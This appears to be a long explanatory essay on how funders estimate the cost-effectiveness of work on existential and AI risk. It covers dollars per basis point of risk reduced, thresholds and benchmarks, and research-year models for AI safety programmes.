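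Thomas Kwa uses the logarithmic assumption to limit how much tractability can vary. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022), he imagines two people who agree that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B. One of them still wants to put significant resources into B, because A might be 100 times less tractable, which would reduce A's advantage to a factor of three. Kwa thinks this claim about tractability is much stronger than it sounds.

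Suppose that doubling the resources spent on a problem typically solves 10% of it. One doubling would completely solve a problem that was ten times more tractable, but such opportunities are rare. Solving 10% of a problem that was ten times less tractable would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources, and Kwa thinks people could do better than that on most problems that are solvable at all. So a doubling should usually solve between 1% and 100% of a problem, the same range as the examples 80,000 Hours gave in 2017.

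Kwa allows that Bernard could be right if B is unusually tractable, if returns are far from logarithmic, or if nobody has a feasible plan for addressing A. The last exception matters a great deal for existential risk, where people often agree least about what would help with the largest problems. Some approaches can also solve only part of a problem; even unlimited research on trojans, for instance, might leave most of the danger from AI in place. Assuming 1% per doubling in such cases, because most problems are at least that tractable, could make a hopeless project look worthwhile if the problem is large enough.

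### From a problem to a project

ITN scores describe the average extra dollar in a field, but funders support particular projects, which can be much better or worse than average. 80,000 Hours notes that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. An excellent team working on a problem with a total of 24 points could therefore easily do more good than a mediocre team working on one with 26. A field can also contain an area that is more neglected than the field's total suggests. Woodside and Hendrycks gave adversarial robustness only one dot for neglectedness, but noted that few academics could afford to study it in large models.

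Comparing a project's estimate with its field's can still be informative. Suppose the invented test for hidden goals, which costs $1.1 million per basis point, belonged to this section's invented field, where a basis point costs $7 million. A dollar spent on the test would then reduce risk about six times as much as the average extra dollar spent in the field. That is possible, but a funder should ask the team why its project would be so much better than others in the field. If the team can't explain this, its adoption or success figures may be too high, or the 2% per doubling may be too low.

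A funder comparing fifty possible problems may only have time to score each one roughly on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Once there is a proposal with a budget, the funder can estimate the project's effect directly and express it in dollars per basis point of risk reduced. Such estimates are hard to make for original research because nobody knows how long a discovery will take, which is one of the reasons 80,000 Hours gives for using the three-factor framework. But the same uncertainty affects the tractability score, which depends on a guess about what twice as many researchers would discover.

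## Dollars per basis point of risk reduced

The hypothetical test for hidden goals would cost about $1.1 million per basis point. To judge that price, a funder needs to know what a basis point costs elsewhere or what it is worth. In 2021, Linch Zhang asked about the value of a 0.01% cut in existential risk, and people answered with both kinds of estimate. NunoSempere lists several of these answers, along with a figure from the funder Open Philanthropy.

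| Source | Dollars per basis point | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Linch Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | a sense of which grants funders accept |
| Khorton, a forum user | $3.5 billion | what it would cost to save as many living people through health charities |
| Open Philanthropy, according to its researcher Ajeya Cotra | $20 billion | a conservative estimate for research on faster responses to new pathogens |
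| NunoSempere, in 2021 | upwards of $70 billion | Khorton's method, with future generations included |

Zhang was comfortable with funding projects at about $100 million per basis point if the estimates were robust. At $300 million, Zhang leaned towards funding work that could not wait. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly against full funding but favoured further research and seed money. Zhang based these rough limits partly on the price of an unnamed project that people had recently changed their minds about funding.

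In 2022 Zhang added a warning that the figures were off the cuff and that other people might build too much on them, which they then did. Thomas Kwa worked backwards from Zhang's estimate to put dollar values on other work in effective altruism. SoGive quoted the warning, then took the median of the answers it had collected, $1 billion per basis point, as a tentative standard for charities. Vasco Grilo, who also collected people's funding limits, used a median of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ of risk removed per dollar in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, which is about $460 million per basis point. The data behind these medians include Zhang's answer and replies to it, so the medians are not independent support for Zhang's range.

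### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

Khorton calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves, on average, 0.01% of 7 billion people, or 700,000. If a good health charity can save a life for $5,000, saving that many would cost $3.5 billion. NunoSempere also counted later generations but discounted each year by 5%, which multiplies the total by 20 and gives $70 billion. With 10 billion people, $10,000 per life and a discount rate of 0.01%, the same formula gives $100 trillion.

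These are estimates of what removing a basis point of risk is worth, not what it would cost. NunoSempere now thinks that confusing the two has inflated people's valuations of projects, and uses headphones as an analogy. Good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to NunoSempere in productivity and mental health, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Someone with a fixed budget should look for the cheapest good pair, and a funder of existential risk projects should look for the cheapest basis points.

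Zach Stein-Perlman, another respondent, noticed this mistake in his own answer. A price is too high if a funder would be happy to buy at it but unhappy to sell at it. Stein-Perlman started with $50 million, which he felt confident could buy a basis point if spent well. He then asked whether he would take that much away from existing work in exchange for one basis point, and lowered his figure to $25 million for well-directed funding.

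The $20 billion figure is harder to classify. It is a cost, but Cotra called the underlying estimate conservative and said that work on AI risk was more cost-effective. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether a project that could absorb a lot of money would be more cost-effective than global health work. If only people alive today count, $20 billion per basis point is about $25,000 per life, several times the cost of saving a life through a good health charity. The pathogen research is more cost-effective only if future people count, or if preventing a catastrophe has some other large benefit.

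American policymakers value a life at about $10 million (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*), much more than Khorton did. At that rate, reducing the risk of death by one basis point is worth $1,000 per person, or roughly $340 billion for the population of the United States. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk can be justified in most of the scenarios he models, even without counting future generations. This supports a larger budget, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two safety projects, because a basis point is worth the same $340 billion whichever project removes it.

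The value of reducing risk does matter to a donor choosing between existential risk and other causes. A Rethink Priorities report on this choice counts only people who live during the next 120 to 180 years. It finds that an existential risk project must reduce risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. That is about $670 million per basis point. By proportion, the project would match the bed nets at roughly $7 billion per basis point, about twice Khorton's figure.

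### Why a high risk can make a basis point worth less

Someone who thinks that humanity is in great danger might expect a cut in the danger to be especially valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that the opposite is often true. He begins with a Simple Model, developed by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

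v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth four times as much as one century if the risk per century is 20%, and nearly a thousand times as much if it is 0.1%.

Suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv.

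Halving this century's risk is worth half the value of one century, and eliminating it is worth only one century's value, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. This is because a higher risk gives the project more to prevent but leaves a shorter expected future to save.

A basis point is an absolute cut in risk, and it is worth less when the risk is higher. If a century is worth v and the risk per century is r, one basis point is worth 0.0001 × v/r. If v is $35 trillion, Khorton's implied price for everyone alive, a basis point is worth $17.5 billion when the risk is 20% per century and $1.75 trillion when it is 0.2%.

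Thorstad tests several changes to the model. In one, the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, so the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first. A 10% relative cut in this century's risk is then worth half the value of the present century if the risk is 20%, and 50 times the value of the present century if the risk is 0.2%. In another, a project reduces the risk in every future century by 10%, but this gains only five ninths of a century's value when the risk is 20%. In all these versions, a higher estimate of the risk never raises the value of reducing it.

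The change that helps the pessimist most is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, an idea often attributed to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Under it, risk is high now because new technologies have arrived before people have learned to manage them, and it will fall to a low level if humanity survives. The table applies Thorstad's formula to a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, starting from 20%, assuming the risk eventually falls to 0.1% per century.

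| How long the dangerous period lasts | Value of the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 |
| Forever (the Simple Model) | 0.1 |

Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false, but a donor who maximises expected value can reply that it doesn't have to be likely. Suppose the donor is 99% confident in the Simple Model and assigns a 1% chance to a single dangerous century followed by safety. The expected value of the cut is then about 0.3 centuries, three times its value under the Simple Model, and most of it comes from the unlikely case. In a discussion of a model by Rethink Priorities, one commenter similarly defended the great value of the future by arguing that most of it lies in worlds with extremely low long-term risk, even if those worlds are unlikely.

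Another commenter replied that people overlook how low the risk must be in such worlds. At today's population and lifespans, a future containing 10⁷⁰ lives requires a risk of about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. People tend to give similar small probabilities to futures with 10⁵⁰ and 10⁷⁰ lives, although 10⁷⁰ could easily be far less likely. A larger population would allow a higher risk, but growing that large would also take a very long time without a catastrophe.

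The reply to Thorstad is therefore arithmetically correct, but it makes the answer depend on probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. Funders who have already decided to spend their money on existential risk can avoid the dispute. They can fund whatever reduces this century's risk at the lowest cost per basis point, whether a basis point is worth $17.5 billion or a thousand times more.

### A floor and a ceiling for the price

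NunoSempere tried to turn this reasoning into rules that a small funder could use. SoGive commissioned the work a few years before NunoSempere published it in July 2026, so some of the inputs are old. The rules set three thresholds: a low price at which funders should be eager to buy, a high price above which they should refuse, and a benchmark in between.

The low threshold, or floor, is the money available for reducing existential risk divided by the total risk. NunoSempere put the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%. These estimates give a mean of $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million.

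If funders never pay more than $5.4 million per basis point, and their estimates of the money and the risk are correct, they can't run out of money before they run out of risk to reduce. Turning down an opportunity at that price to save money for later therefore makes sense only if they expect to find enough cheaper ones. Opportunities become more expensive as people take the best ones, so funders who spend their whole budget will eventually have to pay more than $5.4 million per basis point.

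The floor has to use the same estimate of total risk as the project's price. With $7 billion of funding and a total risk of 10%, the floor is $7 million per basis point, and the invented project's price of $1.1 million is 16% of it. If the total risk is 75% instead, the project's price falls to about $150,000 and the floor to about $930,000, so the ratio is still 16%. If an applicant assumes a high total risk and the funder compares the resulting price with a floor based on a low one, the project will look much better than it should.

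To estimate the ceiling, NunoSempere imagined the largest effort humanity could plausibly make against a threat such as misaligned AI. It would employ 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years at wages of $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and would reduce the risk from 100% to zero. The middle of those ranges implies a total cost of about $32 trillion. Dividing by 10,000 basis points gives a median of about $3 billion per basis point.

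NunoSempere concedes that a limit on what humanity could spend does not logically limit what a small group should pay, since the group may care much more about the future. The argument is that a project above the ceiling could never solve the whole problem, even with all the world's resources, which suggests, though only weakly, that it is grossly inefficient. The ceiling also assumes that extinction is otherwise certain. If the same spending eliminated a 10% risk instead, the ceiling would be about $30 billion per basis point, and Open Philanthropy's $20 billion would fall below it.

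The ceiling is almost 600 times the floor. Most of the 2021 answers fall between them, as do most real projects on Rethink Priorities' assumptions. Its report on existential risk and malaria describes twelve hypothetical projects and classes three as implausible, partly because they remove so much risk for so little money. The most expensive of the three removes 55 basis points per $1 billion, or $18 million per basis point. The invented test for hidden goals removes about 900 basis points per $1 billion, which puts its price below the floor. Either the five factors in the test's calculation are too generous or Rethink Priorities is too pessimistic, and a funder would want to know which before relying on that price.

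### The same benchmark at three prices

A benchmark based on something a funder could buy is more useful to them than a floor or a ceiling. NunoSempere first considered the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants related to existential risk. But the fund's extra grants become less valuable as it spends more, its results probably vary a lot from year to year, and it reviews each application for only about an hour. NunoSempere instead chose technical AI safety research, specifically MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

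It is hard to picture how much one new researcher reduces the risk of a catastrophe, so the benchmark uses four inputs to work down from the whole AI safety community to one person.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk the community has removed | 0.01% | 2% |
| People in the community | 300 | 10,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Average career so far | 3 years | 7 years |

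Multiplying the last three inputs gives the cost of the work so far, and dividing that by the risk removed gives the cost per basis point. NunoSempere reports a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of $26.7 million and a mean of about $94 billion. The same model gives an average of 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point.

The same guesses can give three different figures for dollars per basis point. In an invented example, a project costs $10 million and is equally likely to reduce risk by 10, 1 or 0.1 basis points. The price is then $1 million, $10 million or $100 million per basis point, so the median price is $10 million and the mean price is $37 million. But the project removes 3.7 basis points on average, so a funder who backed many such projects would pay about $2.7 million per basis point.

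The mean price per basis point is high because the price is highest in the worst case. If the project might not reduce risk at all, the price in that case is infinite, and so is the mean, however well the project does otherwise. Rethink Priorities had the same problem with its model and preferred to report benefits per $1,000 rather than dollars per benefit.

Near-zero values probably also explain the $94 billion. NunoSempere recommends using a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, for probabilities. A beta distribution with 90% of its weight between 0.01% and 2%, and 5% on either side, has so much weight close to zero that the true mean price is infinite. A simulation will still produce a finite mean, but the result depends on how close to zero the smallest draw is. The published standard deviation is about 750 times the mean, as one would expect if a few draws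 out of a very large number supplied nearly all of the mean.

The $7.4 million figure is the relevant one for a funder who wants to remove as much risk as possible with a fixed budget, because it comes from the average risk removed per dollar. The choice of summary statistic affects all three thresholds.

| Threshold | Median price | Mean price | Price from average risk removed per dollar | NunoSempere's advice |
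|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | $4.2 million | $5.4 million | $3.5 million | fund enthusiastically if cheaper |
| AI safety benchmark | $26.7 million | $94 billion | $7.4 million | fund if cheaper |
| Ceiling | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion | $1.5 billion | reject if more expensive |

The headline figures mix these columns, since the $5.4 million floor is a mean and the $3 billion ceiling is a median. In the column of means, the benchmark is far above the ceiling, so a funder who relied on means would have to reject the research that NunoSempere recommends as a robust choice. The difference can also decide a real case. The critic who gave developers only a 3% chance of adopting the invented test estimated its cost at $11 million per basis point, which passes easily against the median benchmark of $26.7 million but fails against $7.4 million.

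### Doubts about the benchmark's inputs

SoGive paid for the benchmark but added a note disagreeing with its inputs. It suspected that the community had removed more risk than NunoSempere assumed, and that it had fewer members, with higher annual costs per person and much shorter careers. Three of these four changes would lower the cost per basis point. If SoGive is right about all four, the benchmark is probably too high, and proposals that seem to beat it may reduce less risk per dollar than ordinary safety research.

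80,000 Hours had counted between 100 and 800 full-time workers in the community in 2022. NunoSempere raised the upper limit to 10,000, partly to allow for growth and partly to include people whose research is useful for AI safety but goes by another name. If the cost includes those people, the risk reduction has to include their contributions too. A model that draws the community's size and the risk reduction independently will sometimes combine 10,000 researchers with a reduction of 0.01%, although a community that large would probably have achieved more than a community of 300.

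The 2% upper limit on the risk removed is weakly supported. NunoSempere thought the true figure was definitely below 5% and chose 2% as a reasonable upper bound. Someone who thought the community had removed 4% of the risk would get half the price per basis point at the low end of the range.

The benchmark also measures the average result of past work, while a funder pays for additional work. NunoSempere thinks MATS is probably at least as cost-effective as the community's average because it selects talented people and gives them strong mentors. That judgement may be right, but it covers only one programme, and NunoSempere acknowledges that it would become irrelevant if a billionaire funded every plausible technical project.

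Finally, the benchmark leaves out the harm that the community may have done by advertising AI's power. NunoSempere gives the example of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which people from the closely related rationality community helped to found and whose success attracted imitators. One response is to fund only work that seems unlikely to do harm, such as research on interpreting models. Another is to argue that the publicity has already happened and safety research can no longer add much to it.

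Projects with similar prices per basis point can have very different chances of increasing the risk, even after an estimator subtracts the expected harm. Two of the hypothetical projects in the malaria comparison remove an average of 1.6 and 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, or $625 million and $667 million per basis point. Both have a 90% chance of changing the risk. If the first project changes the risk, it has a 90% chance of lowering it. The second has only a 55% chance of lowering the risk if it changes it, but would lower it by about twice as much. A funder who cares only about the average should be almost indifferent between them. According to the report, a funder who is even slightly averse to making things worse should prefer doing nothing to funding the second project.

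### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

An estimator can simulate a project many times instead of dividing one guess by another. Rethink Priorities released a tool for this in 2023 that compares work on existential risk, global health and animal welfare. Users choose a range for each unknown, such as the project's cost or its chance of backfiring. In each of 150,000 runs, the program draws a value from each range and randomly determines whether the project works, fails or does harm. It reports the average benefit per $1,000 in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a standard measure of healthy years lost to illness or early death.

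Users can see from the individual runs how often a project achieves nothing, which a simple average would hide. Small existential risk projects achieve nothing in almost every run. One of the tool's sample projects on AI lowers the risk by between 0.01 and 0.55 basis points if it succeeds. Even if it succeeded every time, it would prevent a catastrophe in at most about eight of the 150,000 runs, and possibly in none. When users extend the simulated future far enough, those few runs determine the result, and the average can switch between positive and negative each time they rerun the simulation. The developers needed billions of runs to get a stable answer.

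The developers acknowledge that the program draws each input separately, although some are probably related. If projects that are likely to backfire also tend to occur in worlds where humanity would have spread through space quickly, the expected value of the work could be hugely negative. The developers also failed to agree on good default values and told one user to put "very little trust" in the ones they had supplied. Another user objected that people would adopt the defaults anyway.

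### Mistakes in converting units

NunoSempere's list of past thresholds includes the tool's largest sample project on AI, a "megaproject" costing $8 billion or more. The list describes it as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, "or 1 basis point for $1.6M to $4M". But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the range should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point, about 83 times as much. Reading 0.6% as 60% would give $1.3 million to $3.3 million, so a lost percentage sign may explain most of the error.

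At the printed price of $1.6 million per basis point, the megaproject is cheaper than the $5.4 million floor and funders should support it enthusiastically, but at the corrected price it costs at least five times as much as the median AI safety benchmark. Multiplying the printed price by the 60 basis points would have exposed the mistake, because the result is $96 million, not $8 billion.

The 0.6% is doubtful too. It comes from a comment about the model rather than from Rethink Priorities' own summary, and another user noted that the commenter's calculation left out the chance of backfiring. The default settings gave the megaproject a 2.7% chance of having any effect and a 70% chance that the effect would be good, so its chance of success was about 1.9%. According to one description of the tool's settings, a success reduces risk by 0.1 to 5 percentage points. If those settings belong to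 the megaproject, even a 5-point reduction would average out to 9.5 basis points before subtracting any harm. At a cost of $8 billion, that is about $850 million per basis point.

Errors like this are easy to make because writers express the same price in many ways. The following all equal $100 million per basis point.

| Unit | Equivalent figure |
|---|---|
| Dollars per world saved | $1 trillion |
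| Basis points per $1 billion | 10 |
| Dollars per one-in-a-million reduction in risk | $1 million |
| Reduction in risk per dollar | 10⁻¹² |

Writers can also get the arithmetic right and still disagree about how much money a project would spend. A study of how to reduce existential risk by improving powerful institutions included a figure for the Executive Office of the President of the United States. A reader took the summary to mean that $100 million a year for ten years would remove one percentage point of risk, at $10 million per basis point. But the accompanying spreadsheet referred to an effect over a century, and the reader wondered whether the plan was to spend $100 million a year on each institution for a hundred years. In that case, work on the Executive Office would cost $10 billion and remove 13.5 basis points, at about $740 million per basis point.

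The study's author replied that the benefits would arrive over the century, but the cost was a single commitment of $100 million per institution, perhaps spread over several years. That would work out to $7.4 million for each of the 13.5 basis points. The reader still found this optimistic. The author had built the model to compare institutions and advised taking the absolute figures with a "super-extra-giant grain of salt".

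The two readings differ by a factor of 100 because the parties used "century" to mean different things. An estimate should therefore give the total spending, the years in which it would occur, and the years over which the risk falls.

### Opposite adjustments to one estimate

Two people can also start from the same cost per basis point and adjust it in opposite directions. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities estimated the cost-effectiveness of showing that food producers could expand quickly in a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. She arrived at $260 million per basis point, with a 70% range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, and called the estimate extremely rough. It took about ten hours, plus another five to ten after feedback from ALLFED, a charity that works on feeding people after such disasters.

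A website that estimates how many lives donors save has since used AI models to apply Buhl's figure to donations to ALLFED. The resulting estimate assumes that a donation reduces risk by only a third as much per dollar, because Buhl had studied a hypothetical project costing $10 million to $100 million, not an ordinary donation to an existing organisation. This raises the cost to $780 million per basis point. For other work on surviving global disasters, the estimate assumes half as much benefit per dollar as for ALLFED, which raises the cost to about $1.6 billion per basis point.

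A representative of ALLFED argued that the first adjustment should raise the estimated effectiveness of a donation rather than lower it, because the charity had received little money and so had not used up its best opportunities. It was also planning cheaper pilots with similar benefits, such as growing plants under simulated nuclear winter conditions. If a donation were three times as effective as Buhl's project instead of a third as effective, the price would be about $87 million.

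Both sides appealed to sensible principles. A large, well-designed project may be better than a typical donation, and early donations often achieve more than later ones, but neither principle implies a factor of three. The adjustment is small compared with Buhl's own range, whose ends differ by a factor of more than 1,200, but it can still change a decision. Rethink Priorities was using a limit of about $500 million per basis point at the time, so a project at $260 million would pass and one at $780 million would fail.

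ALLFED has an obvious interest in a lower cost per basis point, but its representative also found an inconsistency in the AI models' reasoning. To estimate lives saved this century, the models used an evaluation of ALLFED's policy work and marked down its food pilots because nobody had evaluated them. To estimate the effect on existential risk, they used Buhl's evaluation of a pilot and marked down the policy work because they had no evaluation of it. The representative proposed treating the charity's projects as about equally cost-effective, because ALLFED tries to divide its money so that an extra dollar does equal good in each. A donor could check this by asking what ALLFED would cut if its budget fell by 10% and what it would add if its budget rose by 10%.

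## Counting research years and converting them into risk

Some grants pay for people instead of a particular piece of research. Workshops and student groups, for example, are meant to bring researchers into AI safety or move them to more useful topics, and any effect on catastrophic risk comes from the work those researchers do later. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation that Dan Hendrycks directs, published cost-effectiveness models for programmes of this kind. The models estimate how many research years a programme produces, but not how much it reduces risk. CAIS's modellers thought that basis points of risk would be easier to compare with other work, but that converting research years into them would require strong assumptions about how research improves safety. Evidence is easier to find on how many researchers a programme reaches and what they work on afterwards.

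### What one research year means

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. As *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines it, one QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, and stays in the AI profession. Everyone else's work counts for more or less than this, according to the following formula:

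QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × the sum over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The modellers calculate this total with the programme and again without it. The difference is the benefit.

In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme persuades ten undergraduates to plan careers in adversarial robustness. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. The programme therefore produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total. Without it, the students would have worked on topics with no relevance to safety, so all 11.6 QARYs count as benefit, which is 58 QARYs per $1 million.

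The weights in the full models vary much more than in that example. An hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or a PhD student's time counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour. Research on trojans counts as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, and research on making AI averse to power counts as a hundred times as relevant. Hendrycks and Mazeika rate the three topics equally on importance and equally on tractability, but for neglectedness they give adversarial robustness one dot, trojans two and power aversion three. A funder would get the same relevance weights by treating each extra dot as a factor of ten, although CAIS doesn't derive them that way.

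The time discount is 20% a year, so one research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now. The modellers chose this rate because they think new subfields of machine learning tend to grow exponentially at first, and that a person can influence a field's direction more when it has three people than when it has 300. They found even 30% plausible. They also acknowledged the opposite view, that the most useful safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts, in which case later work could be worth more.

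### From participants to research years

CAIS applied the models to three events for professional researchers, all connected with NeurIPS or a similar conference: a social, a workshop, and a contest called the Trojan Detection Challenge, which had $50,000 in prizes. The workshop had $100,000 in awards, some of them for researchers who included an existential risk analysis in the appendix of their paper. The table adds the adjustments one at a time.

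| Total QARYs after each adjustment | Social | Workshop | Trojan Detection Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants, at 0.6 QARYs each | 180 | 340 | 120 |
| Seniority (professors, engineers and so on) | 400 | 710 | 45 |
| Ability and relevance | 2,100 | 5,200 | 360 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 150 | 360 | 26 |
| **Cost** | $5,200 | $110,000 | $65,000 |
| **QARYs per $1 million** | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

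Adjusting for seniority cuts the contest's total by more than half, because many of its entrants were engineers, and raises the totals for the social and the workshop, because professors attended them. The modellers set ability to average for everyone because none of the three events selected its participants, so ability doesn't change the totals.

Relevance depends on how much a programme changes what people work on. For the contest, the modellers assumed that half of the research by scientists, professors and PhD students was already on trojans and that the other half had almost no relevance, which gives an average relevance of 5.05. They also assumed that the contest moved 2% of this research to trojans. Half of that 2% was on trojans anyway, so the average rises only to 5.15.

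The last adjustment divides all three totals by about 14, mostly because of the discount. At 20% a year, 60 years of steady work are worth about four and a half years of work done today.

### Why a $5,200 social comes out on top

The social event cost about $15 per attendee, compared with about $200 per participant for the workshop and $300 for the contest. Attendees were people who stayed for more than five minutes, and CAIS estimated their number very roughly.

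One commenter read the code to find the source of the benefit. The code appeared to simulate about 312 attendees on average and to raise the average relevance of their research from 0.206 to 0.257. The published totals imply that the average attendee counts as about 2.2 scientists. Multiplying 312 attendees by 2.2 scientists each, the 0.051 increase in relevance, and 4.5 discounted years gives nearly 160 QARYs, close to the published 150.

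So the result depends on the 0.051. The commenter traced it to an assumption that about 103 people each gained 0.2, averaged over 400 attendees. The 400 doesn't match the 312, but fixing this would change the total by less than a third. The commenter was more surprised by the size of the effect, about half a research year per attendee, and asked whether CAIS knew of an especially valuable collaboration that had begun at the event.

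If the social led one professor to move permanently from irrelevant research to trojans, its modelled benefit would be 10 × 10 × 4.5, or 450 QARYs. A one-in-three chance of one such move would account for the whole estimated benefit. That chance isn't absurd for a gathering of several hundred researchers, but nobody measured it. Instead, CAIS asked people who ran such programmes what participants had worked on before and after, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. The modellers called this "not a robust method" and recommended comparing participants' publications with those of a control group.

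The social costs so little that it would still be more cost-effective than the workshop if its effect were only an eighth as large. But a funder can't buy 29,000 QARYs by spending $1 million on about 190 socials. The modellers say socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes, and that a funder with a sizeable budget should probably run several kinds of programme.

Their figures for a cheaper workshop show that the average benefit per dollar can be far from the benefit of the next dollar. Cutting the award money by $75,000 lowers the benefit from 360 QARYs to 250. The first $35,000 therefore produces most of the workshop's benefit, at about 7,000 QARYs per $1 million, while the other $75,000 adds only about 1,500 per $1 million.

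The choice of topic matters at least as much. A hypothetical $50,000 contest on power aversion produces 490 QARYs, 19 times as many as the Trojan Detection Challenge. The modellers note that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's impact by a factor of more than 1,000. Giving power aversion a weight of 10 would cut that contest's benefit by about 90%.

### Paying researchers directly

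CAIS compared its programmes with paying a scientist to study trojans for one year or a PhD student to study them for five years. These two baselines appear below with four programmes for students.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
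| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| CAIS's summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

One year of a scientist's work counts as 84 years because the modellers multiply it by ten for relevance and by ten again for ability. They compare the ability factor to assuming that the funder can reliably pick unusually productive researchers, but they give no evidence that such researchers are ten times as good as average. Most participants in the student programmes have an ability factor close to 1.

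The ranking depends on the ability factor. With average ability, the scientist would produce 17 QARYs per $1 million, slightly fewer than the summer course, and the PhD student would rank last in the table. The relevance factor is generous too, because the modellers assume that the scientist would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. The benefit of hiring the scientist falls by a tenth if they were already working on adversarial robustness, and to zero if they were already working on trojans.

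The discount rate also affects how the student programmes rank. The student group includes PhD students, whose research begins soon, so it ranks first among the four at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones. The Atlas fellowship has the youngest participants, so discounting lowers its estimate the most. The models also leave out Atlas's goals besides technical safety research, and CAIS had not discussed the inputs for Atlas with the fellowship's main organisers.

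Because the QARY counts only research, the models assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. CAIS suggests setting a fixed exchange rate between research years and other kinds of results.

### The AI Safety Camp estimate

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. Evaluators commissioned by its organisers looked up the publications of 101 participants from three of the camps. They found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety afterwards but not before. After excluding those with earlier research experience, they were left with eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

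The evaluators put the true rate at 5% to 10% and the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Their survey was less encouraging, with only four of the 24 respondents calling the camp pivotal. Those four are 17% of respondents but 1.6% of the 249 people the evaluators counted. The evaluating firm disclosed that its directors were alumni, and one of its founders was among the four.

After a reader pointed out the CAIS models, one of the evaluators made a quick comparison between the camp and CAIS's summer course. If a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) of work, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1 million. The evaluator thought this was similar to the figure for the course, but the course's final figure is 19 QARYs per $1 million.

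Another commenter called 333 much too optimistic, and the evaluator revised it. With a 20% annual discount, ten years of work are worth about four and a half. After this discount, the estimate falls to about 75 if only half of the recruits become scientists and the rest contribute nothing. Most recruits also need time to enter the field, and a three-year delay would halve the estimate again, to about 38.

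The evaluator made all these corrections without learning anything new about the camp. The figure of 38 still leaves out relevance. Multiplying it by ten, as CAIS does for research on trojans, would raise it to 380. A funder can't usefully compare the camp's 333 with the Trojan Detection Challenge's 390 unless somebody calculates both with the same weights.

### From research years to risk

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) extends the calculation to a reduction in risk. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between a career in safety research and starting a company to donate the profits. To compare them, Hazem built a calculator, published in April 2026, that expresses the value of a research career as an equivalent donation to GiveWell's recommended charities.

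In the main example, a student graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years, until the assumed arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) in about 2033. New researchers produce less than experienced ones, so Hazem counts the first two years at 0.3 of the field's average and the next two at 0.7, based on publication data from Norwegian universities. This converts the 3.6 years into about 1.7 quality-adjusted years, compared with roughly 15,000 for the whole field. These units are simpler than QARYs because they include no topic weight or time discount.

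Hazem then assumes that each doubling of the field's cumulative research removes 5% of the remaining risk. 80,000 Hours uses the same logarithmic rule for tractability. Hazem took the idea from comments on an earlier estimate and calls it the least certain input, since nobody has measured it. The next input is a counterfactual factor of 30%, to allow for the chance that someone equally good would have taken the job. Hazem calls this figure "a judgment call, not a derivation of anything". The following steps apply these inputs to the next 1.7 years of research.

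| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted years | 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Doublings of the field's research | log₂(1 + 1.7/15,000) | 0.00017 |
| Share of the risk removed | × 5% | 0.0008% |
| Absolute reduction | × 0.75% baseline risk | 0.0006 bp |
| Counterfactual reduction | × 30% | 0.00019 bp |
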